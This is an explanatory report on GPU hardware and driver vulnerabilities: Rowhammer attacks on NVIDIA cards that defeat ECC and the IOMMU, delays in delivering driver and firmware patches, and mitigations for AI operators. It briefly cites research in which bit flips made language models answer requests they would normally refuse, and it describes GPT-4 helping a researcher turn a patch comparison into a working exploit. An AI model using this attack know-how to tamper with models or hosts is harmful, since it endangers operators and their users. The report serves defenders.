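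- They changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent. The models' speed changed by less than 7 percent, so their users might not have noticed any tampering.
- They took over the host computer through bugs in NVIDIA's driver.

NVIDIA's driver shares some areas of main memory with the GPU so that the two can exchange messages, and the IOMMU has to allow the GPU to access those areas. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. In one case, it copied as much data as a message specified without checking that the data would fit, so a hijacked GPU could overwrite the operating system's memory. The takeover worked across driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

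| Attack | Cards with flips | What the attacker gained | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | All GPU memory and all main memory | Off, according to Lin and colleagues |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | The same, and a root shell | Off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | All GPU memory, and a root shell through driver bugs | On |

The driver bugs are the only part of GPUBreach that NVIDIA can fix with an ordinary update, which would make the driver check each value before using it. The researchers reported the attack on 11 November 2025, 143 days before it became public. Their paper lists no CVE number for the bugs and no driver version that fixes them. The only reply from NVIDIA it mentions is that the company might update its Rowhammer notice. The researchers also told Google, which paid them $600.

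Lin and colleagues later used the same route to take over a computer in their GPUThor tests, so the bugs were still present in that machine's driver. They don't name the driver's version, so it is unclear whether a newer one would have stopped the attack. If NVIDIA has fixed the bugs, administrators need to know which version to install. Without a fix, turning on the IOMMU protects them less than they may think.

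### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

Turning on ECC was enough to stop GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. In *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, The Next Web judged that NVIDIA's advice had been correct for the attacks that existed at the time. But there were good reasons to expect ECC would not be enough for long. Researchers had already defeated it on three generations of ordinary computer memory, and Hu and colleagues called it a stopgap.

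The Toronto team reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and also told Google, Microsoft and AWS. Earlier attacks activated the dangerous rows and the decoys about equally often, which wasted much of the available time, whereas GPUThor concentrates on the dangerous rows. The researchers also found that the memory's refresh defence seemed to act only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, which left long gaps to exploit. They could activate the dangerous rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

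They tested one card from each of four models with ECC off, spending 24 hours on each of four banks per card. The next table shows how many flips they counted and how many blocks had two flips, which ECC cannot correct. The "expected" column estimates how many such blocks there would be if the flips fell at random, which is about *n*²/2*m* for *n* flips among *m* blocks.

| Card | Flips in four banks | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips, expected | Blocks with two flips, found |
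|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 |

The estimates are close to the counts, and they help explain why ECC failed so suddenly. The number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so 100 times as many flips produce about 10,000 times as many double flips. ECC had seemed reliable because the early attacks caused few flips. When the researchers ran the older GPUHammer method on the same A6000, they found only 22, and the chance that any two would share a block was less than one in 100,000.

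Three flips in one block are much rarer. The researchers found two such blocks on the A5000 and none on the other cards.

The A5000 had been the most vulnerable of the four all along. The GPUHammer method found 658 flips on it, about 30 times as many as on the A6000. NVIDIA's 2025 notice drew on results from an A6000, so customers could not have known that other models might be much easier to attack.

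#### Results with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards. The Hacker News reported in August that one day of attacks on one bank had caused 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent error. The September version of the paper reports 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error across four banks, an average of 23.5 uncorrectable errors per bank per day, or about one an hour.

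Each uncorrectable error crashes everything running on the GPU. If a cloud provider needs about 18 minutes to restore a machine after each crash, an attacker could keep it out of service for around 5.5 hours a day. The GPU also replaces the damaged row with a spare after each error. A bank has eight spares, and after the ninth error the card marks itself as eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty. The researchers reached that point within 18 hours, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to claim a new card.

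The attacker's program could use the corrupted data before an uncorrectable error stopped it, because programs on the GPU kept running for up to 10 milliseconds after the error. If the error was in a page table and the IOMMU was off, the attacker needed less than one millisecond to gain root access, and kept it after the GPU crashed. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in positions suitable for this attack.

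The silent error caused no crash, so the researchers had time to also use the driver bugs from GPUBreach. This gave them root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

| ECC | IOMMU | How researchers gained control of a computer with an A6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | GDDRHammer, GeForge |
| Off | On | GPUBreach, through driver bugs |
| On | Off | GPUThor, through an uncorrectable error |
| On | On | GPUThor, through a silent error and driver bugs |

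The settings make the attack much slower, which the table does not show. With ECC off, the whole attack on the A6000 took 1.1 minutes, including the search for a usable flip. With ECC on, the search took about four days, though the final stage still took less than two minutes. With the IOMMU on as well, the attack depended on a single silent error found in four banks. Someone who rents a GPU for an hour is unlikely to have enough time for this, while an employee or student with an account on a shared workstation may have a whole week.

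The paper describes root access to the host computer only on the A6000, though some reports could give the impression that it was achieved with all four cards. With ECC off, the researchers took over the GPU's page tables on all four cards in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes. That is the hardest step, and the rest of the attack may well work on the other three cards.

#### NVIDIA's August notice

NVIDIA asked the researchers not to publish until 25 August 2026, when it planned to release a new notice. The embargo therefore lasted 118 days, four weeks longer than Project Zero's standard 90 days. CyberInsider (2026) reported that the researchers kept the work private until NVIDIA had updated its guidance.

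According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, which summarises a report by BleepingComputer, NVIDIA recommended four mitigations: ECC, isolation through the IOMMU, monitoring of memory errors and limits on untrusted programs. The last is hard for a cloud provider to follow, because its business is running other people's programs.

Cloud operators may have used the 118 days to prepare, and publishing sooner would have told attackers that ECC could fail. But customers who had turned on ECC in 2025 spent those four months believing it was enough. None of the August advice reveals how GPUThor works, so a vendor in this position could recommend the extra precautions at once and keep only the attack secret.

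Lin and colleagues wrote that their code, including the programs for the ECC tests, would be available on GitHub, but gave no date. They were due to present the work at a conference that opened on 15 November 2026. The code for GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach is public, so owners of these cards should assume that attackers can get working tools.

### Which GPUs are known to be vulnerable

Researchers have reported bit flips on five NVIDIA models, all with GDDR6 memory: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 workstation cards and the RTX 3060 gaming card. Only the A6000 has been tested in a large survey. Hu and colleagues tested 17 of them and found flips on 16, at rates between 233 and 4,051 per gigabyte using their method. Flip rates on two cards of the same model can therefore differ by a factor of 17, and finding no flips on one card is weak evidence that another has none.

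Owners of gaming cards may not be able to use ECC, which the papers describe as a feature of workstation models. NVIDIA's advice doesn't help someone whose card lacks ECC.

Several other cards showed no flips:

| Card or group | Memory | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | GDDR6, according to the GPUHammer team | GPUHammer |
| A100 | HBM | GPUHammer |
| Eight RTX 6000 Ada cards | GDDR6X, according to Hu and colleagues | GDDRHammer |
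| A30 | HBM2 | GPUThor |
| L4 | GDDR6 | GPUThor |

Lin and colleagues also found none on the A10, L40, RTX 4090, a laptop version of the RTX 3080 and several other cards from the newer Ada generation. The A10 uses the same processor design as the A5000 and A6000, so that design alone does not make a card vulnerable.

These results are encouraging but limited. Lin and colleagues searched only one gigabyte of each card, with attack patterns they had developed on the vulnerable models. Other cards may have a better refresh defence or need a different pattern. A low count can also be misleading, as with the A6000, whose published rate rose from 16 flips per gigabyte in 2025 to more than 114,000 in 2026. Testing is expensive too, because GPU memory is soldered in place and researchers have to buy or rent a whole card to try another memory chip.

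This uncertainty matters most for HBM, the stacked memory in many data-centre GPUs. None of these studies demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM, but Hu and colleagues cite laboratory work that flipped bits in HBM2 chips. The GPUHammer team said the H100, which uses HBM3, and the RTX 5090, which uses GDDR7, were not currently affected. The team reported no tests on either GPU and based this view on their design. Both have additional error correction inside the memory chips, which probably hides single bit flips, but researchers have already defeated similar correction in DDR5, the current memory for ordinary computers.

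The A100 and later server GPUs would also limit the damage from an uncorrectable error, because they can stop the program that hit it without stopping others. This would make it harder for one customer to crash another's work. But these GPUs still use the same kind of ECC, so they would miss a silent error.

NVIDIA's notice covers more GPUs than tests have shown to be vulnerable. According to *GPUBreach*, it indicates that the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may all be affected. That includes the H100, a Hopper GPU, although there is no public evidence of an attack on it.

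There is even less evidence for AMD and Intel cards. The researchers demonstrated all five attacks on NVIDIA cards, and AMD's bulletin doesn't mention any tests by AMD. Every card in the GDDRHammer survey used Samsung memory, as did the A6000 in the GPUThor tests. A Radeon card with the same chips would have the same weak cells and refresh defence. An attacker would still have to work out how AMD's hardware arranges and schedules memory, so the NVIDIA results don't prove that a Radeon card is vulnerable. AMD could settle the question by testing its cards and publishing the results.

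### Who can fix the problem

GPU makers can reasonably say that Rowhammer is a problem for the whole memory industry. They buy their memory chips from other companies, and every kind of memory from DDR3 to DDR5 has shown the same weakness. The GPUHammer team agrees that removing the root cause would mean redesigning GDDR6. One proposal is for the memory to count how often each row is activated and refresh the neighbouring rows before the count gets too high. NVIDIA cannot add that to a finished card, and would need its memory suppliers' cooperation to add it to future ones.

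But a customer buys a complete card from NVIDIA or one of its partners and has no dealings with the company that made the memory. If NVIDIA treats the problem as its suppliers' responsibility, the customer has nobody to ask about it.

The Toronto team says it reported GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor to NVIDIA and cloud providers, and Hu and colleagues say they contacted NVIDIA. None of these accounts mentions telling Samsung, the only company that could redesign the memory in the A6000s. The papers also don't mention whether NVIDIA passed the reports on to Samsung. EU law will require manufacturers to pass on such reports from December 2027.

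The argument about memory makers also leaves out the parts that GPU makers design themselves. The researchers suggest several changes that NVIDIA could make in its driver:

- Keep page tables physically away from data that users control, so that a program cannot activate the rows beside them.
- Place page tables at unpredictable locations.
- Check every value that the GPU sends to the driver, which would close the route GPUBreach used to take over the host.

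Separating page tables from user data is difficult. Hu and colleagues found that the order of rows in the chip does not match the order of their addresses, and that a row could disturb another as many as 15 places away by address. So a driver that left a gap of one or two rows could still place a page table beside an attacker's data. Some changes would also slow legitimate programs. For example, GPUBreach relied on small blocks of memory, but restricting them could make some transfers between the CPU and GPU up to 256 times slower.

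The researchers mention no such drawback to checking values from the GPU, and these checks would help against any attack that takes over a GPU, whether or not it uses Rowhammer. NVIDIA might also be able to shorten the 10 milliseconds during which programs keep running after an uncorrectable error, since Lin and colleagues attribute that delay to NVIDIA's driver.

NVIDIA also designs the memory controller, the circuit that sends commands to the memory chips, so it could change how future GPUs refresh their memory. The GDDR6 standard already includes refresh management, a command that gives a chip extra time to refresh heavily used rows, but it only helps if the controller issues it. Researchers have found that CPUs with DDR5 memory do not use the equivalent feature. Lin and colleagues suggest that the use of refresh management with some GDDR6X memory may be one reason they found no flips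 there. NVIDIA could also choose stronger ECC, which would use more memory and bandwidth.

Memory makers are therefore responsible for the weak cells, and GPU makers for how easily an attacker can use a flipped bit to take control of a computer. NVIDIA cannot offer A6000 owners a complete fix, but it could tell them which driver version checks the GPU's messages, or when it will release one that does.

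## Getting driver and firmware fixes into running machines

NVIDIA, AMD and Arm write fixes, but other people usually have to install them or pass them on, and the causes of the patch gap depend on who has to do this. A data-centre operator has to interrupt work to update a driver. A card maker has to adapt AMD's new firmware to each card it sells, and a phone maker has to build Arm's driver code into an update for each phone.

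### Driver updates in data centres

On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in one bulletin. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), 98 of them were in the display driver, which servers need even without a screen. NVIDIA rated 63 of these high severity and 35 medium. Some were in the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, and others were in firmware. The bulletin also covered at least one critical flaw in NVIDIA's virtual GPU software.

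TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported that NVIDIA's May bulletin had covered only 14 flaws. The increase to 98 doesn't prove that the drivers had become less safe, because the count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. It also adds little to the work of updating, since one new driver version can fix dozens of flaws at once and an operator doesn't have to assess every flaw before installing it.

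Most of the work of installing a fix is taking machines out of service. An operator cannot normally replace the driver while a program is using the GPU, so the operator first "drains" the machine, which means sending it no new jobs and waiting for the current ones to finish. Staff or scripts then install the driver, restart the machine and test it before accepting jobs again. The restart also loads the GPU firmware that comes with NVIDIA's driver.

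Machines training a large model are harder to update, because one job may occupy hundreds of them for weeks, and removing a single machine can stop the whole job. The operator can resume the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, but loses any work done after the last one. Machines on the same job also normally run the same driver version, so the operator cannot easily update them in stages. Machines that answer users' requests are easier to update if other machines have enough spare capacity to take over.

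Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers and updates 50 at a time. If each batch takes three hours, all 20 batches take 60 hours. If the operator also has to wait 24 hours for each batch to finish its jobs, the total rises to 540 hours, or more than three weeks. Draining several batches at once would be faster but would leave more of these expensive servers idle.

#### Driver branches and compatible software

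NVIDIA maintains several driver series, called branches, at once, so an operator can stay on one branch and receive security fixes without taking on all the changes in the newest one. In October 2025 NVIDIA released fixed Linux drivers numbered 535.274.02, 570.195.03 and 580.95.05, according to heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*.

NVIDIA eventually stops supporting each branch. In May 2026 OSG, a consortium of research computing centres, sent its members an advisory about new driver flaws that listed branches 535, 580 and 595, but no longer 570 (OSG, 2026). A cluster still using 570 would probably have had to change branches to get the fix, and changing branches is more likely to break other software than a small update within a branch. Switching before support ends is safer because there is time to test.

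Even the latest security release may leave known flaws in place. Version 580.95.05 was one of the fixed drivers released in October 2025, but GPUBreach still took over a computer running it.

Before installing a driver on every machine, an operator has to check that it works with the CUDA version, AI libraries and container software in use. Some software makers also approve specific drivers. In a 3 September notice on NVIDIA's July driver fixes, Dassault Systèmes (2025), which makes engineering design software, accepted driver 539.41 as compatible on workstations certified for either of two earlier versions. A company that waited for this notice would have installed the fix at least a month after NVIDIA's bulletin.

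Computer makers can add a similar delay. After AMD disclosed a group of graphics driver flaws in August 2025, Dell (2025) listed a corrected driver for one Alienware desktop with a release date of 4 September. Owners who get their drivers only from the computer's maker have to wait for this second release.

#### Unclear responsibility and missing fixes

Operators don't always know whom to ask about an update. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone running Dell GPU servers for a financial company asked whether a fix from the May bulletin was mandatory, given that the servers had no connection to outside networks. Dell had advised them to contact NVIDIA, but they had no NVIDIA support licence.

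The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10, but an attacker already had to be able to run a program on the server. Cutting the servers off from the internet makes that less likely, but it doesn't stop an employee with an account or a malicious program that someone has copied onto the server. The update is therefore much more urgent if many people can run their own programs than if one trusted team controls all the software.

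Some flaws will never get a fix that operators can install. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, covers a flaw in the remote-management firmware for some AMD products that could let a privileged attacker read a small area of memory. The entry lists "No fix planned" for AMD's Instinct MI300X and MI300A accelerators but gives their status as "Unaffected". A scanner that reads only the status could report these machines as safe, so operators should also check the wording of the record.

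An operator can measure its own patch gap by recording the driver version on every machine each day. The number of machines still vulnerable, and which of them accept programs from outside users, are more useful to track than the average delay alone. If 95 percent of machines receive a fix within a week and the rest wait six months, the average is about 16 days, but an attacker needs only one of the machines that are still waiting.

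### Radeon firmware and the card makers

AMD designs Radeon GPUs, but other companies build most of the cards. Each card has firmware called a vBIOS (video BIOS), which starts the GPU and contains settings for that card. A vBIOS made for one card may not work on another with the same GPU. AMD therefore depends on card makers to prepare, test and distribute vBIOS updates.

*Own a Radeon RX 7000 Card?* (Schroth, 2026) reports that Sapphire began posting security updates for eight Radeon RX 7000 models in early October 2026. Gigabyte also released updates and referred customers to AMD notice AMD-SN-6023. AMD had not published that notice, so customers could not find out what the flaws were or how serious they might be.

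AMD told the hardware site Hardwareluxx that it was distributing the fixes before disclosing the flaws to give card makers and their customers time to update, according to a 13 October summary in 华商网's *AMD确认RX 7000显卡安全更新* (2026). AMD called this its standard process, said it had no reports of attacks using the flaws, and advised owners to install the firmware as soon as it was available.

Other card makers took weeks longer:

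| Card maker | First update | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sapphire | Early October | Eight GPU models, with some card versions excluded |
| Gigabyte | By 13 October | Several cards |
| ASRock | 29 October | Ten cards |
| XFX | November | Not stated in the coverage |
| PowerColor | 1 December | At least 37 card versions |
| Asus and Acer | None by 31 October | None |

The dates for ASRock, Asus and Acer come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági frissítést kaptak az Asrock kártyák* (2026). The same site's *BIOS-frissítést kapnak a PowerColor Radeon kártyák* (2026), published on 3 December, did not list Asus or Acer among the companies that had released updates. But it also left out XFX, which had released one, so Asus or Acer may have done so by then too.

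PowerColor's update came at least seven weeks after Sapphire's, so owners of cards with the same AMD GPU had very different waits depending on the brand. Some owners could still be waiting after their card's maker announced an update. ASRock's first release, for example, did not cover the RX 7600, the RX 7900 GRE or some versions of the RX 7700 XT and 7800 XT.

#### Risky updates without an explanation

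Installing the firmware also carried a risk. Based on user reports, ASRock's first update, version 1.0.5, appears to have disabled some RX 7900 XT and RX 7900 XTX cards. Tom's Hardware's *ASRock quietly rolls out new firmware after disastrous previous update* reported on 11 November that ASRock had replaced it with version 1.0.6. ASRock did not say what the new version changed or whether its warranty covered the damage.

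Windows Forum's *ASRock RX 7000 vBIOS 1.0.5 Update* (2026) pointed out that ASRock had also not confirmed that version 1.0.5 contained AMD's security fix. Owners were being asked to risk their cards for an update whose benefit neither company had explained.

PowerColor's updater required AMD driver version 26.10.2 or later. That version could write excessive amounts of data to storage drives, so TecStudio's *PowerColor libera firmware com correções de segurança para Radeon RX 7000* (2026) passed on advice to install 26.11.1 or 26.11.2 first. HardverFokusz.hu reported complaints from PowerColor users that the tool failed to recognise some cards and updated only one chip on some cards with two vBIOS chips. An owner who later switched to the other chip might unknowingly return to the vulnerable firmware.

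AMD's decision to wait made some sense, because publishing the details in early October would have helped attackers while most card makers had no fix to offer. But attackers could already download Sapphire's new firmware and compare it with the old version. As the weeks passed, skilled attackers had more time to work out the flaw, while ordinary owners still lacked the information to decide whether the update was worth the risk.

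AMD had still not published the bulletin in November, according to TousLesDrivers' *AMD publie une trentaine de bulletins de sécurité en novembre 2026* (2026). AMD could have released a severity rating, a list of affected products and a general description of the possible harm without revealing how to carry out an attack. A list of card makers with their expected release dates would also have helped owners and put some pressure on the slowest companies.

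#### Fixing flaws before disclosing them

AMD and NVIDIA often release driver fixes before disclosing the flaws. AMD's main graphics bulletin of November 2026 mostly covered flaws it had fixed that spring or summer. NVIDIA released a GeForce driver on 28 April that fixed the flaws it disclosed in May, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* noted. Early fixes protect people who update regularly, but anyone who waits for AMD's security bulletins before updating starts months late.

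Releasing the fix first works less well if the fix isn't available for every affected product. TousLesDrivers describes a flaw in the driver for Vega graphics, which AMD builds into its Ryzen 4000 and 5000 processors. AMD's bulletin disclosed the flaw and listed version 26.10.1 as the fixed driver, but owners of these processors could not install it because it was available only for newer graphics designs. AMD expected to release a corrected driver for the Vega processors later in November.

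AMD handled a flaw in its Linux GPU driver in a similar way. AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference* lists fixes dated 20 July 2026 for many Ryzen processors. SecurityWeek reported that when AMD disclosed the flaw, it still planned to release fixes in October for embedded processors, which are used in industrial and other specialised equipment. The flaw could crash a system but was not known to expose data, so disclosing it early was less dangerous than disclosing a flaw that let attackers take control.

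Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in over 50 advisories that November, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

### Arm's fixes and the phone makers

Arm's Mali GPUs are a well-documented example of fixes that took too long to reach phones. In June and July 2022, Google Project Zero reported five flaws in the Mali driver to Arm. Arm fixed them in July and August and published the corrected source code. Project Zero reported in a November post, *Mind the Gap*, that all the Mali phones it had tested were still vulnerable.

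Arm had fixed the flaws quickly, but the chipmakers and phone makers had not yet passed the fixes on. Google's Pixel phones were among the affected devices still waiting for the fix, even though Google's own researchers had found the flaws. The phone makers didn't include the CVE number that Arm had assigned in their bulletins, so owners couldn't easily tell whether they were protected.

The main change since then is that Project Zero's early announcements let outsiders see the delay sooner. But there is still little evidence that fixes reach phones faster, because Project Zero did not know when any phone had received the six mobile GPU fixes on its November 2026 list.

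The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could help more directly. From December 2027 it will hold phone makers responsible for handling vulnerabilities in the whole product, including the GPU driver they get from a supplier. It will also generally require them to provide security updates for at least five years, but it sets no deadline for individual fixes.

Owners can check the date of their phone's latest security update, but a recent update does not necessarily contain a specific GPU fix. For owners to confirm the fix, the phone maker would have to list the CVE number or the Mali driver version in its bulletin. A company that manages thousands of phones could require such listings as a condition of purchase.

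### An incomplete fix in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

An operator may install a fix promptly and still be vulnerable because the fix was incomplete. This happened with the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, where a flaw that lets a program escape its container can expose everyone using the same server.

The Hacker News reported three serious flaws in the toolkit in less than ten months. Operators may have had to update the toolkit or NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPU software in Kubernetes clusters.

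| Flaw | Reported | Severity score | Vulnerable toolkit versions | Fixed toolkit | Fixed GPU Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 27 September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | 24.6.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 12 February 2025 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 18 July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |

The first flaw was a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks that something is safe, such as the location of a file, and uses it a moment later. An attacker who changes the location in between can make the program use something it never checked. In the toolkit, a specially made container image, the package from which a container starts, could gain access to the host's files.

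NVIDIA released its fix, version 1.16.2, in September 2024. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz then found a way around it, and NVIDIA issued a second fix in February 2025 under a new number, CVE-2025-23359. A server updated on the day of the first release therefore remained open to the same kind of attack for about four and a half months.

In April 2025 the security company Trend Micro published its own analysis showing that the first fix had been incomplete. Its findings mainly concerned versions up to 1.17.3. Version 1.17.4 was vulnerable only if an administrator had turned on an optional feature that let containers supply certain CUDA libraries. Because the analysis came two months after the second fix, some operators may have thought that version 1.17.4 had failed too.

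#### How a retest could have caught the gap

The simplest retest is to run the original attack against the corrected version. This is necessary, but it can give false assurance if the developer has blocked only that form of the attack. NVIDIA described the consequences of the first two flaws in almost the same words, saying that a crafted container image could gain access to the host's file system. A better test would therefore have tried to gain that access in several ways.

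A tester could place a harmless marker file on a test server, outside any container, and check whether any of a range of specially made containers could read it. Since the flaw depended on timing, the test would have to run many times. Adding a short pause between the toolkit's check of a file location and its use of that location could make a rare failure easier to reproduce. The test should cover every place where the toolkit uses a location that the container can influence.

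Such a test would probably have exposed the second flaw before NVIDIA released the first fix, because the same result was still possible in the toolkit's default configuration. Outside researchers could also have run the test if NVIDIA had given them the proposed fix during the embargo, as some vendors do with Project Zero.

Wiz found the third flaw in the "hooks", small programs that the toolkit runs while setting up a container. An attacker could use some of them to run code with elevated permissions. A test aimed only at the timing error would have missed the flaw. Finding it earlier would have required a review of everything the toolkit does with high privileges on behalf of a container.

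NVIDIA was right to give the incomplete fix a new CVE number. Many operators would already have marked CVE-2024-0132 as closed and might not have noticed a change to the old bulletin, but their scanners could flag a new CVE.

### How attackers use a released patch

Attackers can learn about a flaw by comparing the software before and after a fix. For example, a new check on the size of a message suggests that the old version accepted messages that were too large. Versions of a vBIOS are harder to compare than versions of software with public source code, such as the Container Toolkit, Arm's Mali kernel driver and the kernel part of NVIDIA's Linux driver.

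An incomplete patch is especially useful to an attacker because it shows which part of the software was weak while many operators believe they are safe. In the Container Toolkit case, anyone studying the September 2024 fix could have found the remaining gap before Wiz reported it, though there is no public evidence that an attacker did.

Attackers have exploited the delay in delivering GPU fixes to phones. In December 2022, Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers and spyware companies, found an attack on users of Samsung's web browser that relied partly on a Mali driver flaw (*Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms*, 2023). Arm had fixed this publicly known flaw about eleven months earlier, in January 2022, and warned that attackers were using it, but Samsung's latest firmware still did not include the fix.

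Figures for software in general suggest that attackers often move much faster than that. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, studied flaws that attackers first exploited in 2023. Of the 41 flaws first exploited after a patch was available, attackers exploited 12 percent within a day of its release, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. Most of the flaws had nothing to do with GPUs, and the study left out the many flaws with no known exploitation. It therefore shows how quickly a successful attack can follow a patch, but not how likely an attack on a particular GPU driver is.

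AI tools can help people study a patch faster. In April 2025 the security researcher Matthew Keeley described using GPT-4 to compare the old and corrected code of a widely used networking program. The model identified the cause of the flaw and helped him produce a working attack before anyone had published one. The source code was public and the flaw was relatively simple, so the method might not have worked on GPU firmware. But models available in late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4, and operators can't safely assume that attackers will need weeks to understand a driver patch.

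The cluster in the earlier example needed more than three weeks to update all its machines. By then, on Mandiant's figures, attackers might already be using the flaw. The operator could reduce the danger without speeding up the rollout by starting with the machines on which outside customers can run programs and leaving those used by a single trusted team until last. For a critical flaw on shared machines, it may be worth saving a checkpoint and stopping a long training job early, since the operator would lose only a limited amount of work and can calculate how much in advance.

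## Protecting AI systems while a fix is missing or partial

Operators can reduce the risk from a GPU flaw before a complete fix is available. The right precautions depend on which GPUs they have and who can run programs on them, so it makes sense to check both before changing any settings.

### Step 1: list the GPUs and their software

For each machine, the operator should record the GPU model, the memory type, the firmware and driver versions, and the version of any container software. The operator should also note whether the card supports ECC, and whether ECC and the IOMMU are on. NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, reports much of this, but the operator usually has to look up the memory type in the card's data sheet.

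The exact GPU model matters because cards with similar names can differ. Researchers have found bit flips on the RTX A6000 but not on the RTX 6000 Ada. Security advisories can be too general to show whether a particular model is affected. The Software Vulnerability Group of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, warns EGI's members about flaws. Its advisory *HIGH risk GPUBreach vulnerability* (2026) described RTX-series cards in general as having GDDR6 memory, although the RTX 5090 has GDDR7.

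A list of GPUs kept by hand soon goes out of date, especially where machines come and go. OSG, a research computing consortium (formerly the Open Science Grid), pools machines from many institutions. In August 2026, it could tell members only that the pool had "previously included" two GPU models with GDDR6 memory, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti (OSG, 2026). A script that updates the list every day would avoid this uncertainty.

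### Step 2: find where untrusted code runs

LeftoverLocals and the GPU Rowhammer attacks all require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. The attacker doesn't need an account to do this, because, as The Next Web points out, downloaded models, packages that a training script installs and sandboxed AI agents all run on the GPU. A file that contains only weights cannot hammer memory, but many models come with code that runs when someone loads them.

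| Setting | Access an attacker needs first | What the attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated training cluster | A staff account, or malicious code in something the team installs | The model's weights, hidden damage to the model, control of servers |
| Cloud that shares GPUs between customers | A paid account on the same GPU as the victim | Other customers' prompts, replies, weights and keys, or control of the host |
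| University cluster | A student's or researcher's account, or a stolen password | Other users' data and control of a shared server |
| Phone or laptop running a local model | A malicious app, game or software library that the owner installs | The chatbot's replies, or administrator rights on a laptop with a vulnerable card |

A dedicated training cluster has the fewest potential attackers but some of the most valuable data. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on the HBM GPUs that many such clusters use, so flaws in drivers and container software are the more immediate concern there. If a cluster uses workstation cards that are vulnerable to Rowhammer, an attacker could also change how a model behaves. *GPUBreach* cites earlier research in which flipping at most 25 chosen bits made language models answer requests they would normally refuse.

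In a cloud that shares GPUs, an attacker can pay for access. The GPUBreach researchers copied secret keys, as well as a language model's weights from GPU memory. With ECC on, the danger to other customers is less clear. Lin and colleagues took over an ECC-protected A6000, but they assumed nobody else was using it, which made its memory layout predictable. Other customers' programs would make the layout harder to predict, but they would not stop the attacker from crashing the card.

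If the provider instead gives each customer a virtual machine with a whole GPU, the driver that GPUBreach attacks runs inside the attacker's own virtual machine. Taking over that driver should gain the attacker little, provided the IOMMU stops the GPU from accessing the rest of the host's memory. The next customer could still receive a GPU with fewer spare memory rows, because repeated uncorrectable errors use them up.

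University clusters have many users, run long jobs and often use workstation cards, so an attacker may be able to run GPUThor for the days it takes when ECC is on. The attacker could then gain control of a server that holds other groups' work.

The risk to home users is easy to overstate. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the GPUBreach researchers, said that the attack "affects every GPU user", according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. But the team's driver attack worked on a laptop with an RTX 3080 only with simulated bit flips, because the researchers could not produce real ones on that GPU. If someone finds a way to flip bits on such cards, their owners will have few defences, since the researchers say nothing mitigates the attack on consumer GPUs without ECC, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system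 takeover via GPU rowhammer*.

Phone GPUs use the phone's main memory, so attacks on graphics memory do not transfer directly. But *GPUBreach* mentions an attack, Grand Pwning Unit (2018), that used a phone's GPU to flip bits in that memory. LeftoverLocals is the better-documented risk for someone running a private chatbot on a phone. Trail of Bits notes that an attacker could hide the attack code in a library that other apps include, so even an honest developer's app could contain it.

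#### What is known of real attacks

The papers and advisories on LeftoverLocals and GPU Rowhammer describe laboratory demonstrations rather than attacks on real victims. This is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited these flaws, because reading leftover memory creates no log entry and a Rowhammer crash can look like an ordinary hardware fault. Attackers have exploited other GPU flaws, including a Mali driver flaw used in a 2022 attack on Samsung phones.

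Rowhammer attacks are also becoming easier to attempt. The Next Web reported that the GPUThor code would become public on 15 November 2026, so operators should now assume that attackers have it.

#### What cloud providers have said

The Toronto researchers told AWS, Google and Microsoft about GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor. The university says they reported GPUBreach in November 2025, more than four months before the attack became public. The researchers' papers do not quote AWS or Microsoft on whether their customers were at risk. Google paid a bounty for the GPUBreach report, which suggests that it considered the research valid, but the bounty does not show whether Google Cloud's own machines were vulnerable.

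To protect customers, the researchers did not name the two cloud providers that had ECC off by default, so those providers' customers cannot tell from the paper that the warning applies to them. Microsoft told CERT/CC that the LeftoverLocals behaviour was "by design", which was no more useful to someone renting a GPU on Azure.

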